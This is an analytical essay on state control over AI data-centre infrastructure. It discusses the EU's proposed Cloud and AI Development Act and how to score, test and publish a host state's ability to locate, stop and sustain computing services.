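The evaluators rely on the bidder's answers, its supporting documents and public information. The tender had 43 questions, 19 of which bidders had to answer separately for every technical layer, and the evaluation also covered subcontractors and suppliers. This is thorough, but a bidder can claim that its service would survive the loss of its foreign vendor without having tested this. The European Commission acknowledges that checking these self-declarations took considerable effort. It also considers SEAL-4 unrealistic for now because the EU depends on foreign chips.

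The framework is a tool for choosing suppliers, so it leaves out some of what a host state needs to know. Bidders earn points for investment and employment in the EU, but none of the listed criteria covers whether a public authority could stop a customer's computing job.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which would apply similar criteria to public bodies' cloud purchases throughout the EU. The proposal has four assurance levels, and a service must meet every requirement of the lower levels to reach a higher one.

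| Level | Who checks | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself, usually followed by a national authority | A company established in the EU, with its equipment and customer data there |
| 2 | Independent auditors | Staff and technical support in the EU as well, and safeguards against foreign disruption |
| 3 | Independent auditors | No foreign control of the provider, unless the Commission has recognised the controlling country |
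| 4 | Independent auditors | No foreign control of the provider, without exceptions, or of the software's development |

The hypothetical site could reach level 1 at most, because the engineers with administrator access work abroad. Level 1 would be enough for public activities that governments do not classify as important for public order. Governments would have to choose level 2, 3 or 4 for other public activities.

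The European Commission's annexes to the proposal exclude hardware from the criteria. An accelerator that accepts only a foreign vendor's firmware would therefore not automatically lower a service's level, although auditors would look at how the provider handles firmware updates. The list of suggested evidence includes contracts, ownership records, access logs, source code and tests of replacement software. It omits a disconnection test, but auditors may ask for evidence that is not on the list.

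The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. heise online's *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz* (2026) reports that the draft position of Parliament's lead negotiators became available in late November. If the two institutions adopt the act, it will not apply to most public buyers for at least another year.

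Groups disagree about whether the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act goes too far. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents the objection from CCIA, a technology industry association, that the proposal discriminates and could fragment the market. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that most of those who call the proposal discriminatory are from outside the EU, while several European groups support it.

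Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the proposed act would probably preserve the status quo. About 70 percent of public activities would stay at level 1, and level 2 would still leave room for "sovereign" services involving the largest US cloud companies. They want the criteria to include critical hardware. They also worry that geopolitical pressure could influence the Commission, which would decide which foreign countries qualify for level 3. One condition is that the country has no measures to force a provider to disrupt its service. The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 would make this condition hard for the United States to meet.

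### When the weakest layer sets the limit

Cruzes describes AI infrastructure as a stack of layers that rests on electricity, cooling and physical space. Better software can use the available power more efficiently but cannot make up for a shortage. The limit also depends on the workload, so a region without the conditions for large-scale training may still be able to run batch analysis, which can wait or move to another site.

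The simplest way to turn this into a score is to take the lowest layer's result. This suits the sustain function, because a service needs every layer at once. Suppose separate tests at the invented site give success rates of 0.95 for power, 0.9 for cooling, 0.9 for the network, and 0.26 for logins and management software. The service cannot succeed more often than its weakest layer, so 0.26 is an upper limit. If the layers fail independently, the success rate is

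0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.26 ≈ 0.20

A perfect result for power would raise the combined success rate only to 0.21, whereas raising the result for logins and management software to 0.9 would bring it to 0.69. These figures assume that failures are independent, which they may not be. Depending on how failures overlap, the original four results are compatible with any success rate from 0.01 to 0.26, so the state also has to test the whole service together.

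The weakest-link rule is wrong for measuring a state's ability to stop the machines, because officials need only one method that works. If cutting the power succeeds in 80 percent of attempts and shutting down the cooling in 75 percent, and the two fail independently, the state can stop the machines 95 percent of the time. The weakest-link rule would give 75 percent and understate the state's control. Cruzes's argument is about what a region can run, so it should not be applied to a government's ability to halt machines.

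### The average and the minimum

Suppose the host state has run 20 drills of each function at the invented site and judged each one against a specification it fixed in advance.

| Function | Successes in 20 drills | Score | Success rates compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | 18 | 0.90 | 68–99% |
| Observe | 12 | 0.60 | 36–81% |
| Direct | 10 | 0.50 | 27–73% |
| Stop | 19 | 0.95 | 75–99.9% |
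| Sustain | 4 | 0.20 | 6–44% |

The average is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.95 + 0.20) ÷ 5 = 0.63, and the minimum is 0.20.

A budget office can use the average to see how often the state succeeded overall, with every function counting equally. If the drills stay the same from year to year, the average can also show whether spending on control has helped. The minimum is useful to a regulator who needs to know whether the state lacks any function the regulator considers indispensable. A government could use it as an entry requirement, as the Commission does with SEAL.

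Neither the average nor the minimum shows which function is missing. A second site with the scores for stopping and sustaining swapped would have the same average (0.63) and minimum (0.20), but there the state could keep a hospital's service running and usually could not shut down a dangerous AI system. A health minister would prefer the second site, and an official responsible for AI safety would prefer the first.

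Chance also tends to lower the minimum. Even if all five functions had a true success rate of 0.8, the lowest of their five scores would average only about 0.7. A state that compares its minimum with another state's should therefore check how many drills and functions each figure covers.

### The same drills, sorted by opponent

The 20 drills of each function covered three kinds of opposition. In eight, a team with the operator's passwords resisted the state. In another eight, the operator cooperated, but officials blocked the vendor's updates, support and licence renewals. In the remaining four, the operator and the vendor both refused on their home government's orders, and officials assumed that every other supplier from that country would withdraw too.

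| Function | Operator alone | Vendor alone | Both, with their home government | All drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 0.90 |
| Observe | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 0.60 |
| Direct | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Stop | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 0.95 |
| Sustain | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0.20 |
| **All functions** | **0.50** | **0.90** | **0.35** | **0.63** |

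If only the vendor refuses, the operator's engineers can still find, monitor, direct and stop the machines for the state. However, the hospital's service failed in four of the drills that tested this case, because software licences ran out before the required 60 days were over. If the operator refuses, the state can still stop the site but has never kept the service running.

The state can also use this table to decide what to buy. Longer licences might raise the vendor's successes from four out of eight to all eight. The overall average would then rise to 0.67 and the minimum would double to 0.40, but the hospital would still lose its service every time the operator left. To prevent that, the state needs its own passwords, a control plane and a trained team.

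The most important column depends on the dispute the government expects. The government might plan for only the operator to refuse in a dispute over unpaid taxes, but for both companies and their home government to refuse in a diplomatic crisis. Counting companies by nationality helps here because it shows which suppliers could receive orders from the same government.

Four drills are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 19 and 99 percent, and even eight out of eight are compatible with a true rate as low as 63 percent. The state should therefore publish the number of drills along with the percentage.

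### Untested cells

A vendor that attacks is also more dangerous than one that refuses to help, so eight successes against a vendor that only withheld updates do not show that the state would keep control during an attack. The table needs another column for a hostile vendor. No drill can reliably trigger a hidden off-switch that officials do not know about, so the cells that drills cannot fill should be marked "untested".

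Officials should not leave untested cells out of the average, because doing so can inflate the score. If they had never tested sustain, the state's weakest function, the average of the other four would be 0.74, which is 0.11 higher than the average of all five. The state should instead report a range. The average would be 0.59 if the missing function scored 0 and 0.79 if it scored 1, so the state should report "0.59 to 0.79, sustain untested". The minimum would be "at most 0.50", because the missing score could be lower than the lowest known one.

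Results from other cells can sometimes narrow the range. If the two companies together can do everything that the operator can do alone, the state's true success rate in directing the machines cannot be higher against both companies than against the operator alone. However, a state that can cope with each company separately may still fail when they act together, so the separate results do not set a lower limit.

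### How long a result stays valid

Under the European Commission's proposed act, auditors would review each positive audit every year, and providers would have to report material changes as soon as possible. Governments would repeat their risk assessments at least every two years. The Commission would review the criteria at least every 18 months.

A yearly review is a reasonable minimum for the hypothetical site, but some results go out of date sooner. If the operator replaces its control plane, officials should repeat the drills in which the operator resists. After a major firmware update, they should retest what the machines can do without the vendor. New owners may have a different home government, which would change who belongs in each column.

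Some results go out of date even if nothing at the site changes. Suppose the site renews all its software licences for one year on 1 January. In spring, the licences would cover the 60 days for which the hospital's service has to survive. From early November they would not, although the machines, staff and contracts would be the same. The state could avoid this by renewing licences well before they expire.

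Cruzes points out that a data centre may stay within its water permit in winter but exceed it in summer, when cooling needs more water. A state that tests the site only in winter could therefore overestimate how many accelerators it can keep running in summer.

Each cell of the table should therefore show the date of its last test. Once a result is too old, officials should mark it "expired" and treat it as untested when they calculate the average.

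### How to improve a score without improving control

A government can change its average without changing the drills by choosing different weights. With 40 percent for stopping, 30 percent for locating and 10 percent for each of the other functions, the invented site scores 0.78. With 60 percent for sustaining and 10 percent for each of the others, it scores about 0.42.

The choice of opponents has a similar effect. If 16 of every 20 drills involved only the vendor's refusal, and the other four were split evenly between the two harder cases, the site's average would be about 0.80 at the same success rates. Officials who wanted a high average could therefore run more of the easy drills. Fixing the weights and the number of drills in advance makes this harder, as does having them set by a body that will not be judged by the result.

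Under minimum thresholds, a provider that has just reached SEAL-2 may have little reason to improve until it is close to SEAL-3, and it can concentrate on the documents that evaluators check. The proposed act reduces the risk of outright cheating by requiring independent audits from level 2 upwards. Providers would pay for the audits, but the fee could not depend on the result. If a provider supplied misleading information, even through negligence, the national authority could withdraw the provider's recognition.

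Political aims can also enter the score. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of Parliament want the act to strengthen control over essential technologies and help European companies grow. Both aims may be worthwhile, but they need separate scores because a local provider can create many jobs and still depend on a foreign licence. Szczepanski (2026) points out in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* that the proposal never defines “sovereignty”, which makes the two aims harder to separate.

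### What to publish

If the host state published the full table, the operator could see that the hospital's service failed in all twelve drills in which the operator refused to help. It might then ask for a higher price or resist a new regulation more firmly. A foreign intelligence agency could learn which methods of stopping the site are effective and which take too long.

But complete secrecy would let a minister claim almost anything. It also hides less from the operator than it seems to, because the operator knows its own systems and probably took part in some of the drills. It mainly keeps the results from everyone else, including the hospital that relies on the site.

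Under the proposed act, a public register would list recognised services and show withdrawn recognitions for five years, but auditors would have to keep providers' confidential information secret. The host state could similarly publish its specifications, the number and dates of its drills, and a broad result for each function. A parliamentary committee and an independent auditor would see the full table. Officials could release the details of a weakness after repairing it, but they should warn the hospital at once if its service is at risk.

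### When the government is the danger

A high score shows that the state can control the hardware, whatever it uses that control for. The ability to identify who is training a dangerous model could also reveal which journalists use an AI service to analyse leaked documents. A government can use the same power to cut off a banned customer or an opposition party. For example, Iran complained about unauthorised Starlink terminals, which many Iranians used to get around their government's internet shutdowns. If Iran had scored higher on locating the terminals, their users would have had less freedom.

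This is a serious objection to treating more control as better. It applies most strongly to observing and directing, which let a government single out individual customers. Shutting down the whole site would affect every customer, as well as the government's own services. Sustaining is the least threatening of the five, although a government could use it to keep a surveillance system running after its foreign supplier had withdrawn in protest.

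Legal limits are part of the answer. The European Commission's proposal would let national authorities inspect premises and seize information, but it would also give providers the right to be heard and to challenge the measures in court. At the invented site, the state could require a judge's approval for any order against a single customer and keep a record that the ministry cannot edit.

The state can also test these limits with drills in which an official without a judge's approval orders technicians to cut off a newspaper or open the hospital's records. A drill would succeed only if the technicians refused and the system blocked the order. The results belong in a separate table, because adding them to the control score would let a government offset abuses with faster shutdowns. Such drills would be of little use under a government that controls its judges, and foreign companies and governments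 might then have good reason to want that state's control to remain incomplete.
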